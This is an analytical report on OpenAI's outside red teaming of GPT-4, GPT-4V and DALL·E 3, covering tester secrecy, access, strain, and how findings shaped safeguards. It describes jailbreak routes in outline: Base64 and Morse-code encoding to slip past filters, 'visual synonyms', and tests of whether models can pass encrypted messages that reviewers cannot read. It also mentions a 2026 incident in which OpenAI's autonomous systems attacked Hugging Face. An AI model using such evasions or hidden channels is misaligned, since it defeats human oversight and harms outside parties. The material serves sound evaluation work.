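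The timing is also a reason for some caution. Labenz published the story within days of 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and accused him of not being consistently candid. Labenz offered his experience as a clue to what the board might have meant, though he did not believe he had caused the dismissal. Wiblin warned listeners that Labenz's explanation was somewhat at odds with journalists' reporting, and that nearly everyone involved denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused the dispute. These doubts affect Labenz's theory about Altman much more than his account of his own experience a year earlier.

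Several things support his account. His essay and his spoken account agree on the main events. He included unflattering details about himself, such as how he got around the ban on benchmarks, and he praised OpenAI at length as well as criticising it. OpenAI also thanked him, along with other testers, in the GPT-4 system card, despite having removed him.

What he had agreed to is less clear. In his account of the call, the staff said that talking to outsiders was inappropriate, and he mentions no contract. He later said he had been in a position where he knew nothing and couldn't talk to anyone, which suggests that he understood the work to be confidential. But he had joined through a customer preview, and his terms may have differed from those Freedman signed. How harsh the removal looks depends partly on whether he broke a written agreement or only failed to meet an expectation.

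### Whether the secrecy was justified

OpenAI had a commercial reason for secrecy. A competitor who learned before the release how good GPT-4 was could have moved money and staff into larger models sooner.

Some people who care about safety also worry that any spread of news about an unreleased model would speed up a race between developers. Labenz believes that the tester who reported him feared this. He disagreed, but developers do react to one another. Steven Adler, who led the early part of GPT-4's deployment at OpenAI, told The Cognitive Revolution that when another developer allowed some use of its model without a particular guardrail, OpenAI took that into account in deciding whether to allow it too. Adler was talking about rules for customers, so this is only indirect evidence of how developers would have reacted to news of an unreleased model.

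The weakest part of Labenz's case is that he told several friends outside OpenAI how capable GPT-4 was, with no control over whom they told. Most companies would object to that. His conversation with the board member is easier to defend, because a director helps to govern the company, and telling her about its own model gives a competitor nothing. OpenAI could have forbidden testers to talk to outsiders and still given them the name of a director to contact. That would have protected the secret at least as well, and Labenz would have had less need to talk to his friends.

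Secrecy can also keep dangerous information from spreading. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse a model, and they recommend information controls, strict access rules and responsible disclosure. Anthropic's researchers point out in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) that red teaming data can help make models safer but could also be used to train more harmful ones. These risks are a good reason not to publish working attacks, but they have little bearing on Labenz's removal. He had published none, and the board member did not need instructions for an attack to understand his complaint that the safety measures were failing.

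A better argument for OpenAI is that testers were looking at an unfinished product. Labenz later conceded that he had seen "a slice in time", when the company was still trying out different safety measures. Lauren Kahn, who examined how the model might assist cyberattacks on military systems, and other security testers told Murgia that the model's answers became considerably safer while they were testing it. If Labenz had gone to a newspaper in October 2022, readers would have learned about faults that OpenAI partly corrected before it released the model.

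This argument supports a delay more strongly than it supports refusing to answer testers' questions. OpenAI could have told Labenz in general terms that it would make the model refuse more requests, try its methods on a weaker model first and take several more months. He became much less worried once he could see some of this for himself. Telling him in advance would have carried some risk of a leak, but he already knew the more valuable secret, that GPT-4 existed and what it could do.

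The main argument against broad NDAs is that companies have their own reasons to keep bad news quiet. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that most organisations that do red teaming have strong incentives not to share their findings, because the material is offensive and may reveal embarrassing details about their systems. They wanted to change those incentives so that more organisations would publish when it was safe and useful. OpenAI did publish a good deal of unflattering information about GPT-4. But while an NDA is in force, the company alone decides what becomes public.

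Secrecy also made it hard for Labenz to get a fair hearing inside the company. The team that ran the red team received his complaint, declined to answer it, ended his access and then advised the board member not to trust him. Each decision may have been defensible, but the people he was complaining about became an important source for her on whether to believe him. After hearing from them, she stopped discussing the matter with him.

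Secrecy does not fully explain how little the board member knew. Labenz himself said that a director of a company that had just built a model like GPT-4 could have asked to use it. He thought Altman might also have failed to convey the model's importance to the board.

It is unclear whether the removal made GPT-4 less safe. Labenz had already delivered his warning, and the board member told him she would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely. The company strengthened the model's safeguards before the launch more than four months later, as its staff had said it would, and no evidence connects this with his complaint. OpenAI did lose a very active tester, who estimated that for a while he had written about half of all the posts in the red team's channel.

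On the available evidence, OpenAI had fair grounds to object when Labenz described an unannounced model to his friends. It is harder to defend the lack of an approved way for testers to raise a serious concern with someone senior to the team in charge, especially after Labenz had warned that team he planned to do so.

### Other ways to raise a concern

In OpenAI's later guidance, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that instructions to testers may describe the model, its existing safeguards, the risks that matter most and how to record results. A tester with such instructions would know more than Labenz did, but the list does not include the conditions for release or a person to contact if the testing team's answer is unsatisfactory. The paper recommends mental health resources for people who deal with harmful content, but not for the strain Labenz described, of believing that something is badly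 wrong and having nobody to discuss it with.

In their conclusion, however, Ahmad and colleagues call for red teaming to be paired with thresholds set by someone outside the company and with accountability for the risks testers discover. With a published threshold, Labenz would have had an answer to his question about release conditions. Testers could then have judged whether their findings meant the model was not ready, and a company that released it anyway would have had to explain why.

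Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, proposed a public ledger of incidents involving language models, similar to the systems for reporting consumer fraud. Testers and ordinary users could then report problems to someone other than the developer. Such a ledger works for products that people already use, but it would not have helped in October 2022, when an entry about GPT-4 would have revealed that the model existed.

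Proposals for a legal safe harbour have a similar limit. In computer security, a safe harbour protects hackers who do research in good faith and follow either rules agreed in advance or a vulnerability disclosure policy. Advocates want the same protection for people who test AI models, because someone who probes a chatbot for dangerous answers may well break the company's usage policy, and the company can then close the account or take legal action.

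A safe harbour of this type mainly protects independent researchers who examine released systems, sometimes without the developer's consent. Labenz had OpenAI's permission to attack GPT-4. He lost access to the model because he told people about it, and OpenAI had no obligation to give him access. To help someone in his position, a company would have to promise not to drop a tester who reports a concern in good faith, and say who may receive such a report. A director, a regulator or an independent safety body would be a reasonable choice.

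Whistleblower laws could impose such a promise, but their effect would depend largely on whom they cover. A law that protected only staff from dismissal would have excluded all the outside experts who tested GPT-4, whether or not OpenAI paid them.

Labenz put some hope in the commitments that OpenAI and other developers made at the White House in July 2023, which included independent testing of their most advanced models before release. He thought a company that had publicly promised this could not again remove a tester for a cautious internal complaint. But a developer could keep the promise while still choosing the outside testers and requiring them to keep silent.

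In 2024 he told Sherwood News that red teaming would probably end up in the hands of a truly independent organisation. That August the US standards agency NIST had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to models before release. A public agency is in a stronger position than a single expert because its staff can report problems to their own managers. Leonard Tang, whose company Haize Labs tested GPT-4o for OpenAI, doubted how effective the agency would be, because he found its framework for managing AI risks too vague about what to test.

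## Model access, time and support for individual experts

Labenz left the GPT-4 red team months before the release, so he judged OpenAI's safety work by versions of the model that the public never used. The experts who stayed longer also worked on unfinished versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the experts had early versions, including GPT-4-early, and precursors to GPT-4-launch whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI did its own adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, a few days before the release.

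OpenAI ran the testing in rounds. It added a layer of safeguards, had people attack the result, made changes and started again. Some faults lasted through several rounds, and Pakzad told Murgia that she still found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities in later versions. Other findings went out of date, and an expert who saw only a September version could not know whether a fault would still be there in March.

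### Why OpenAI set the base model aside

In the system card, OpenAI compared GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch and left out the base model, because the experts had trouble using it to bring out the behaviour they were looking for. A base model only continues text, so a chemist who wants an answer has to write what looks like the beginning of a document containing it. That takes practice, and an expert with ten hours to give could have spent most of them learning how.

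Experts studying misuse probably lost little by not having the base model. Labenz argued on The Cognitive Revolution that a model trained only to please its users may be worse than a base model, because harmful material is much easier to get out of it. He put GPT-4-early in this category. If he was right, experts could learn more from GPT-4-early than from the base model about how much GPT-4 without safeguards could help a malicious user.

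OpenAI also left image input and custom fine-tuning out of the card's scope. Labenz confirmed that he and the other testers had no access to GPT-4's visual abilities.

### The trade-off between early and late versions

In 2024 Ahmad and colleagues set out what a company gains and loses by giving testers each kind of version.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without mitigations | What the model can do at an early stage, in time to influence its further training | Hard to use, may understate the model's abilities, and differs from the eventual product |
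| Unreleased, with some mitigations | Whether refusals hold, and what abilities the later training added | Still differs from the product in how safe it is |
| Unreleased, with safeguards in both model and product | How the product's own safeguards work | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that real users face |
| Released product | What users actually meet, including connected tools | Users already have access |

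GPT-4-early falls between the first two rows, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions but had added few safeguards.

Early versions also take more work to provide because engineers may have to train them or keep them running specially for the testers. The results may then be useless to the company because the next version behaves differently. For example, Labenz soon found that GPT-4-early would answer almost any request, but when he asked about this, staff told him that they would not release it in that state. However, OpenAI used GPT-4-early throughout the card to describe the risks of GPT-4 with minimal safeguards, which it could not have done with results from the finished model alone.

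Refusals in late versions of a model hide what it knows, but experts need a late version to test how well those refusals work. A company that wants to learn both has to pay experts to test an early version and a late one.

Testers can't find every problem, even with the last version before release. Heather Frase, who had experience with operational tests of defence systems, told Murgia that things behave differently once people use them in the real environment. Labenz found a couple of weaknesses in the public version of GPT-4 in its first week and reported them privately to OpenAI because he thought some could cause real harm.

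### Working conditions in the autumn of 2022

Labenz has given the most detailed description of what testers had to work with. It covers about two months, and other testers may have had different tools.

He used OpenAI's playground, a web page where developers type text and the model continues it. The playground had no chat window, so he began each re-enacted consultation by writing a few sentences to set the scene, then played the patient.

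The model had a context window, the amount of text it could take into account at once, of 8,000 tokens, including its own replies. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Labenz estimated that 8,000 tokens were enough for about 45 minutes of spoken conversation, so he could fit a whole medical consultation into one session. When he ran out of room, he had the model summarize the conversation in about 1,000 tokens and began a new session with the summary. He could not test GPT-4 on very long documents. OpenAI later offered a version with a 32,000-token window, but he never saw it during the project and did not know whether it existed then.

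The playground also gave the model no way to act on the world. Labenz got round this by having GPT-4 write a program to run the model's code, and he supplied his own key for Google's search service. The set-up worked poorly. When he asked whether Queen Elizabeth II, who had just died, was still alive, the program found the right web pages but looked for one exact phrase in a headline, did not find it and concluded that she was alive.

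White had more success. He used plug-ins that gave GPT-4 access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and the model found a place that could make the compound it had suggested. It is unclear when he had these plug-ins or who provided them. The two cases suggest that a tester's estimate of the danger depended a good deal on what the tester could connect to the model.

Labenz told 80,000 Hours that he saw three or four versions of the model in two months. One was the safety edition, which testers could easily lead into answering harmful requests.

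Labenz found OpenAI's ban on benchmarks odd and partly evaded it. The reason for the ban is unclear, but the company may have worried about leaks, since a benchmark score is a single number that is easy to remember and pass on. Testers who obeyed the ban could describe GPT-4's abilities only in words. They had no common measure for comparing the model with published results or comparing its successive versions.

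Testers also had no launch date to plan around. Someone with 20 hours to spare could use them all in September or save some for a later version, without knowing how many more versions there would be or whether OpenAI would release the model before they used the rest.

### Six months of testing and a few days of work

Murgia reported that the GPT-4 programme as a whole ran for six months, which fits OpenAI's own dates. Her interviewees each spent 10 to 40 hours on it. Spread evenly over 26 weeks, that would be about 23 minutes to an hour and a half a week.

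The experts probably worked in short bursts, and many would have missed some versions altogether. The statement that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months is accurate, but it could easily mislead readers into thinking that 50 people worked on it full time.

Labenz's two months of testing are not good evidence of how long the programme lasted. In his first account, in spring 2023, he said the programme had eventually wound down. He did not disclose until November that OpenAI had removed him. One phase may well have ended at about that time, but OpenAI went on testing until March.

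The waiting period had some value beyond the hours that outside experts put in, because OpenAI's staff could use it to develop safeguards. Labenz praised OpenAI for holding back a finished and obviously valuable technology for six months, and said he knew of no comparable case.

### Access to GPT-4V and DALL·E 3

OpenAI published less about the experts' working conditions in its next two exercises. According to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI finished training the model in 2022 and gave early access from March 2023, about six months before it published the card. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the model from March to early August through Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for them, and more than 1,000 other people took part in a three-month trial. The card gives these periods for the trials with ordinary users, but neither dates nor hours for the expert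 red teaming.

The experts evidently tested at least one early version of GPT-4V. When testers asked it to choose between options and explain the choice, it often produced stereotypes, so OpenAI made the model refuse such requests about people. Testers with medical training approached the model both as laypeople looking for advice and as professionals.

OpenAI limited this exercise to the risks that images added. It judged that images made little difference to what GPT-4 could do in areas such as weapons development and self-replication, so it relied on the earlier assessment for those areas. The 2022 testers' work therefore supported the release of a second product, which they had not seen.

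For DALL·E 3, OpenAI described access in more detail. Testers could use the image generator through the programming interface or through ChatGPT, at various points in the generator's development. The two routes sometimes had different safeguards. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 rewrote each request and was supposed to remove the names of public figures. It could also refuse a request. The same request could be refused through one route and produce a picture through the other.

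Ahmad and colleagues later treated this choice of interface as part of designing an exercise. Testers can run many inputs automatically through the programming interface, or use the consumer product to see what an ordinary user would experience. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several outputs side by side, with set questions for the tester to answer about them. These platforms produce more structured data, but testers who have to fill in a form for every answer are less likely to explore and find something unexpected.

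### Guidance and feedback

Labenz's main complaint about support was that OpenAI's staff gave testers little direction or coaching. When one tester reported in the group's channel that the new model was no better than GPT-3, Labenz was sure the tester had worded the prompt badly and posted an alternative that got a much better result. He said staff took some part in the discussion but seldom gave this kind of help.

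In a safety test, an expert who can't get a good answer from the model may report that it is harmless, and a more skilled person with bad intentions may later find that it can do harm.

OpenAI staff would not comment on what the testers thought of the model. Labenz found this so frustrating that he asked whether someone had coached them to play down its importance. They said no. One explained that OpenAI had been excited about earlier models that turned out to matter less than it had expected, and Labenz accepted this as sincere.

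Some of the vagueness may have been deliberate. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks, so that they can explore freely. In more structured exercises, it tells them which subjects to test and what kind of attacker to imagine. Open-ended instructions are a reasonable way to start testing a model that nobody understands well. But that doesn't explain why testers got so little help with wording their inputs, since such help would not have restricted what they looked for.

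The dispute over the safety edition, in which staff could not reproduce a failure Labenz had reported, also suggests a lack of routine. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. A slight change in wording or a different model version can also change the result. By 2024, OpenAI usually had testers record findings in a set format, with elements such as the exact input and output, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reasons for it. Labenz's screenshots probably contained much of this information. It is unclear whether staff ever confirmed his findings.

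### Why testers disagreed about the exercise

Many of the testers Murgia interviewed said OpenAI had carried out a rigorous safety assessment before the launch, but she did not report how many. Labenz, one of her interviewees, said in November 2023 that the red team had not been "that good of an effort".

Timing explains much of this. Labenz was describing August to October 2022, when the group was new and the safeguards barely worked. Murgia published her article in April 2023, after people who had stayed longer had seen the model improve. Labenz became much more positive after seeing the later versions. Two weeks after the release, he said that OpenAI had done well on safety since the period when he was testing.

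The testers' fields made some difference too. Sap studied toxic language, the sort of output that refusal training reduces most visibly, and he praised the removal of overt toxicity. Pakzad, who looked for stereotypes in two languages, was less satisfied. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, worried about what models could do once connected to bank accounts and other services, and he wanted much more robust evaluations before that happened. But field can't explain Labenz's complaint about coaching, which wasn't about a particular kind of risk.

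Effort explains that better. Labenz read the channel day and night, so he noticed how rarely others posted and how little staff replied. A lawyer who tested the model for 15 hours and sent in a report might have needed no coaching and would hardly have noticed its absence. The lawyer would also have had little basis for judging OpenAI's assessment as a whole, beyond seeing that the model got safer and that staff took the report seriously.

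The two opinions are also about different things. A company can run its outside testers badly and still do a thorough job overall, because it has its own staff and tests. On balance, Labenz is the better witness to how OpenAI ran the group in its first two months, and the others are better witnesses to how the model changed afterwards. None of them can establish how good the whole assessment was, because they saw only part of it.

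### Psychological strain

Experts who looked for hateful or violent output had to read any they elicited. It is unclear how many hours they spent reading it, but the amount must have varied widely. Röttger tested for extremist content and advice on self-harm, while an economist in the same group might have seen almost no such material.

Labenz limited how much racist and misogynist text he generated with the early version. Such text was so easy to produce that he saw no need for many more examples, and he did not want to read it. He was free to do this because nobody had assigned him a quota or a subject. An expert whom OpenAI had recruited to test hate speech would have found it harder to avoid.

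He still had some disturbing sessions. In one, he played a radical who wanted to slow down AI development. Over a few exchanges, the model went from suggesting articles to suggesting targeted assassination, and when he asked for names, it gave them, along with reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that the moment was chilling, and said on his own podcast that he had finished the project in a daze. He blamed some of the strain on the secrecy and the staff's silence.

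It is unclear what support the GPT-4 experts had. OpenAI's labellers could decline tasks they found unpleasant, but it is not known whether the experts had a similar formal arrangement.

In a 2024 OpenAI paper, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that red teaming may cause psychological harm and lower productivity, because participants have to think like adversaries and deal with harmful content. They recommended mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, which would mean telling people what they are likely to see before they agree to take part. This is hard to do well with a new model, since the company is hiring testers partly to find out what the model will produce.

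The paper describes the risk as especially serious for people from marginalised groups. This complicates recruitment, because a person who belongs to a group that a model insults is often the best judge of the insult, but is also more likely to be hurt by reading hundreds of them. Recruiting more such testers, for fewer paid hours each, would spread the burden. The paper also suggests that automated methods could reduce the time people spend on unpleasant material.

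Advice on protecting testers appeared before research on how they fare. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, also from 2024, discusses the psychological effects and draws on the experience of content moderators, who review disturbing posts for a living. Like the OpenAI paper, it gives good reasons to expect harm but does not measure how common or severe it is. The comparison with moderators fits the GPT-4 experts only partly, because a moderator may do the work full time for years and most of these experts did it for a week at most. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers about their well-being in 2022, but they worked under different conditions.

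### Testing time since 2025

Some later models were tested for less time than GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers across the industry often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

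The GPT-4 experts had been better off in this respect, because they saw the model months before launch and with few safeguards, while OpenAI could still act on what they found. Testers who receive a finished model shortly before its launch can still find faults, but a company that has already set a launch date is less likely to change much.

Longer access would also be more useful now than it was in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues expected that testers would need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models, and more effort to break through stronger safeguards. Labenz needed only minutes to defeat the first safety edition. If a safeguard takes weeks to defeat, a test that lasts a few days may find nothing and make the model seem safer than it is.

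Apollo argued that even a long test of the final version would come too late for some risks, because a company may use a model internally well before releasing it, and the model could do damage there. It cited a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and wrote that the problem had arisen in development, long before final testing could have detected it. Apollo wanted to become one of the testers with deeper access, so it has an interest in the matter, but its point about timing is sound.

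In September 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI would allow outside assessments during training as well as before launch. At that stage, OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms of access. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

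These "embedded assessors" have access to some internal models and training processes, which no GPT-4 expert is known to have had. But critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the terms much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

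*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed minimum testing period. A legislature would forbid companies to use a powerful new model internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear. GPT-4 was tested for about twice the proposed maximum before its public release, but the proposal concerns internal use, which usually begins much earlier. A rule that counts calendar days would also need to cover how much work testers do, since most of the GPT-4 experts worked for no more than 40 hours in a six-month programme.

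## How experts' findings were used and credited

Outside experts could report problems to OpenAI, but only the company could change the model or its release plans. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that the experts' early findings led to safety research and further testing. It said it had reduced the risk in many of the areas they identified, but that many risks remained.

### From a tester's report to a changed model

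The process started with a written record of the tester's prompts and the model's outputs. According to a 2024 account by Ahmad and colleagues, after a round of testing OpenAI's staff had to work out whether an existing policy covered each example and, if so, whether the output broke it. If no policy applied, they could write a new one or change how they wanted the model to behave. They could then add a mitigation and turn the tester's prompts into an automated test for later versions.

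Paul Röttger tested GPT-4 for extremist content. Sifted reported that he told OpenAI about harmful outputs, that the company dealt with them, and that the model refused when he later tried the same prompts. Such a retest is useful but limited, since a model that refuses one prompt may still answer a reworded version. Some fixes also failed on the original wording. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card includes a request for an antisemitic statement that Twitter would not remove. GPT-4-early suggested several ways to disguise the statement, and GPT-4-launch wrote a politely worded version of it instead of refusing.

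Deciding whether a policy applied could be harder than fixing the model. Röttger told Sifted that people in his field talked most about content that is "awful but lawful". Some versions of GPT-4 gave less obviously harmful answers, such as hedging when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. A rule against insults or dangerous instructions would not cover that answer. In *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), the research institute Data & Society warned that testing a system for "fairness" without an agreed definition would probably lead to arguments over whether a result was unfair. OpenAI had to take a position on such questions before it could train the model. Maarten Sap, who tested how GPT-4 portrayed different genders, told Murgia that the company had made some politically loaded choices to counter the biases he found.

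OpenAI used prompts written by its testers to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, although most of the prompts used for this came from ordinary users who had consented. It also used its models to rewrite forbidden requests as very similar but harmless ones, and trained GPT-4 to answer those. Without this second step, training on a tester's report about poisons could easily have made the model refuse to discuss cleaning products.

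Testers found that early versions of GPT-4V drew conclusions about people that a photograph could not support. OpenAI staff reviewed examples from the testing and added them to the training data so that the model would decline questions such as what personality type a person in a picture had. In OpenAI's internal tests afterwards, the model refused every request of this kind. The share of refusals in the short, plain style that OpenAI wanted rose from 7.5% to 50%.

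A model with a perfect refusal rate may also turn down reasonable questions. OpenAI called its approach conservative and hoped to relax it where the risk was low. Blind people who tried GPT-4V had repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, and OpenAI was working on a way to provide them without naming anyone.

Some findings led only to a warning or a partial fix. Medically trained testers found that GPT-4V read scans inconsistently and could confuse a patient's left and right sides. OpenAI then declared the model unfit for medical use. It also made the model refuse some hateful requests, but the model could still praise lesser-known hate groups when a user showed it their symbols.

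OpenAI turned testers' prompts into automated tests for the image generator DALL·E 3. Testers had found gaps in how the system handled misleading pictures, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts modeled on some of theirs. A classifier then checked whether the chatbot either refused each request or rewrote it sufficiently before passing it to the image generator.

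Prompts from red teaming can be a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI published scores for a classifier it built to detect sexual images. A score of 100 means the classifier perfectly separates acceptable from unacceptable images, and 50 is no better than guessing. The first version scored 98.4 on a red-teaming set but only 63.7 on images from early users. After OpenAI improved the training data, the scores were 98.8 and 85.1.

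### Andrew White's chemistry test

In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI described a test in which an unnamed red-teamer connected the model to a literature search and to tools for looking up chemicals and suppliers. The combined system could find compounds similar to a given one and check whether they were for sale. The published example started from a leukaemia drug, but OpenAI wrote that someone could use the same approach to find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

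The tester was almost certainly White, who used similar tools in his nerve-agent test. OpenAI wrote that the tester had added the tools, so White probably supplied them himself.

The tester also tried to buy one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address instead of a home address, but the compound still arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI did not know whether the supplier had recognised the buyer as a university researcher or had made a mistake. It concluded that such purchases involved some friction and that more suppliers and countries needed investigation.

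OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that experts' recommendations and data had contributed to its mitigations, such as extra training data to help GPT-4 refuse requests on how to synthesize dangerous chemicals. Murgia went further, reporting that White's findings had allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results would not appear in the public version.

That is probably too strong. A model can learn to refuse plainly dangerous requests, but a request for a purchasable alternative to a cancer drug looks like ordinary research, and so does each step in answering it. OpenAI told Murgia that it had tested plug-ins before launching them. It had also written in the card that powerful models should be tested together with the tools, people and institutions around them. Such testing is a fair response to White's result, but it is a much larger task than training refusals.

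### Encoded text

Testers found that GPT-4 could translate text into and out of codes such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Any computer can decode Base64, but a person or a simple filter looking for forbidden words in plain English may miss those words once they are encoded.

The discovery prompted OpenAI to build further evaluations of whether the model could encrypt or compress text so that another model could decrypt it. If models could do this reliably, they might be able to exchange messages that human reviewers couldn't easily read. Ahmad and colleagues do not give the results or mention any change to GPT-4, so the only known effect of the finding is more testing.

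A related weakness turned up after GPT-4's release. In a later addition to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI acknowledged that when GPT-4 refused a request in English, users could sometimes get images from DALL·E 3 by writing the same request in Morse code. It thanked Shane Jones, a software engineer who was not on its list of GPT-4 testers, for being the first to identify the problem publicly. The testers had identified a real type of weakness, but even with their warning, OpenAI did not find every version of it before the public did.

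### Advice on the release of DALL·E 2

OpenAI followed the advice of the outside researchers who tested DALL·E 2 and limited its first release to trusted users. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that a small group of users would help researchers learn about problems they could not predict.

A restricted release also limited the harm from faults that OpenAI did not know how to fix. For example, when the company tried to remove sexual material from the training data, partly to protect women, the model produced fewer pictures of women in general. Brundage told Vox that competition was another motive for the release, because some OpenAI researchers could see others catching up. A small preview let the company show its work early while following the testers' advice, so the advice may have been fairly easy to accept. It is unclear whether OpenAI rejected any of the testers'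 other suggestions.

The forecasters OpenAI recruited predicted that delaying GPT-4's release by a further six months and announcing it more quietly would both reduce the risk of a race between developers. OpenAI published these predictions in the GPT-4 system card, along with its doubts about how much a quiet announcement could achieve, but did not say whether the forecasts had changed its plans.

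Testers of the DALL·E systems also found that users could get forbidden pictures with harmless words, such as "red liquid" instead of "blood". Ahmad and colleagues wrote that OpenAI strengthened its defences against these "visual synonyms" before deployment. Yet early versions of DALL·E 3 had the same weakness, which is a good reason to keep old findings as automated tests. OpenAI concluded that checking users' requests was not enough and also used measures such as a filter on the finished images.

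### Names in the acknowledgements

OpenAI thanked 41 outside testers by name in the technical report, although it had consulted more than 50. The list includes White, Pakzad, Ovadya and Röttger, as well as Labenz, despite his removal.

The GPT-4V card lists 25 people and the DALL·E 3 card lists 16. Seven people are on both lists, and Lauren Kahn is on all three, so OpenAI was already calling on some people repeatedly. It didn't say how many people took part in either of the later exercises, so readers can't tell whether it left anyone out.

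All three lists come with a statement that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies". This protects testers who disagreed with the release from seeming to approve of it, but it doesn't cover whether they thought OpenAI had described their findings accurately.

It is also unclear whether testers reviewed the text before publication. OpenAI wrote in the two later cards that testers had "informed" both its risk assessments and the cards. That could mean they commented on drafts, or only that staff used their reports. Ahmad and colleagues list four main steps in an exercise, from choosing the testers to combining the data and creating evaluations, and none involves sending testers a draft.

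OpenAI rarely attributed a finding to a named person. It usually wrote that "red teamers" had found something, or described the work of "one expert red teamer". OpenAI's staff got more specific credit than individual outsiders did. According to Gaulkin, Sarah Shoker, a research scientist at the company, was credited with the red teaming on non-proliferation, humanitarian law and national security.

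There are good reasons to leave testers' names out. A chemist may not want to be known for designing a weapon with a chatbot, and several people may have contributed to one result. But without names, testers have difficulty showing what they contributed. For example, the GPT-4 card includes requests for al-Qaeda propaganda and for a white nationalist's Twitter profile. Both resemble prompts that Sifted associated with Röttger. He may have written the requests in the card, or the reporter may have taken the examples from it.

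Combining the findings can also hide disagreement. OpenAI wrote that testers had compared GPT-4 with search engines on a set of questions about weapons, and that GPT-4 had sometimes saved several hours of research without loss of accuracy. Kahn, who spent about 10 hours testing GPT-4, mostly on a version without safety measures, told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary". Gaulkin also reported that no one had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. Other testers may have made the comparison with search engines, but OpenAI did not say how many people or questions it involved, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result.

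OpenAI published few examples from the weapons tests. Shoker explained on Twitter that the aim was to inform well-meaning readers without helping malicious ones. That is a good reason to withhold prompts and answers, but publishing the number of testers and questions would not help anyone build a weapon.

### What testers made public

After the launch, testers described their work mainly in interviews. These were less detailed than a research paper, but testers could raise concerns that OpenAI had played down or left out of its own account.

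Aviv Ovadya argued that the exercise had been too narrow. He told Marketplace that red teamers attack a system to see where it fails, and a "blue team" defends it. But GPT-4 could also damage things outside the system, such as public institutions and people's trust in what they read. He therefore proposed "violet teaming", in which people would also use the technology to defend those institutions, for instance by building tools that recognise when someone is using a model for fraud or manipulation. He wanted developers to give the people building such defences access to a new model, and to do as much of this as possible before the public release.

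Ovadya reasoned that calls to slow down AI development were unlikely to overcome the economic incentives, so society needed to become more resilient quickly. GPT-4's refusals can't stop a criminal from switching to another model, but his proposal would help with that problem. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation researcher, told Gaulkin that such switching was his bigger concern, because other developers might release models without OpenAI's safeguards.

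Fraud detectors may not work well enough, and a model's developer has little reason to provide the time and money needed to build them. OpenAI took a small step in a similar direction with DALL·E 3 by working on ways to detect whether the system had made an image and exploring partnerships with the platforms where such images spread. Nothing indicates that Ovadya's argument was the reason.

Roya Pakzad examined how GPT-4 treated gender, race and religion in English and Farsi, with particular attention to head coverings. She found that it fabricated more in Farsi than in English, which matters because a user who reads only Farsi can't check an answer against a better one in English. She told Murgia she worried about losing linguistic diversity and the culture behind languages.

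OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had designed and tested its safety measures mainly in English and from an American point of view. It expected them to make mistakes in other languages, such as labelling harmless text as hateful.

Pakzad continued this work as a senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, where she evaluated the safety of AI in several languages. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla combined her evaluations with a tool for running guardrails, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs against a safety policy. Many guardrails are built on language models, so the project examined whether they had the same inconsistencies between languages as the models they check.

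Sara Kingsley, a labour economist who tested GPT-4, proposed that companies advertise a model's harms and risks clearly, "like a nutrition label". Such a label would have to show how often each problem occurs, which the cherry-picked examples in the GPT-4 card can't do.

### Who decides what to fix and publish

Röttger thought it a serious problem that private companies decide what their models may say, with little oversight from auditors or governments. OpenAI decided which of the testers' reports mattered, chose the fixes, judged whether the fixes had worked, and wrote the public account. John Burden, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that internal testing can put organisations under pressure to "shove things under the rug". He also praised OpenAI for publishing an unusually extensive card.

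Ahmad and colleagues point out that OpenAI has disclosed details of its red teaming, such as its scope and selected examples, in system cards for several models. They accept that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is safe or acceptable, but they think red teaming is still useful if the company considers the results carefully. They also want more public input on how models should behave.

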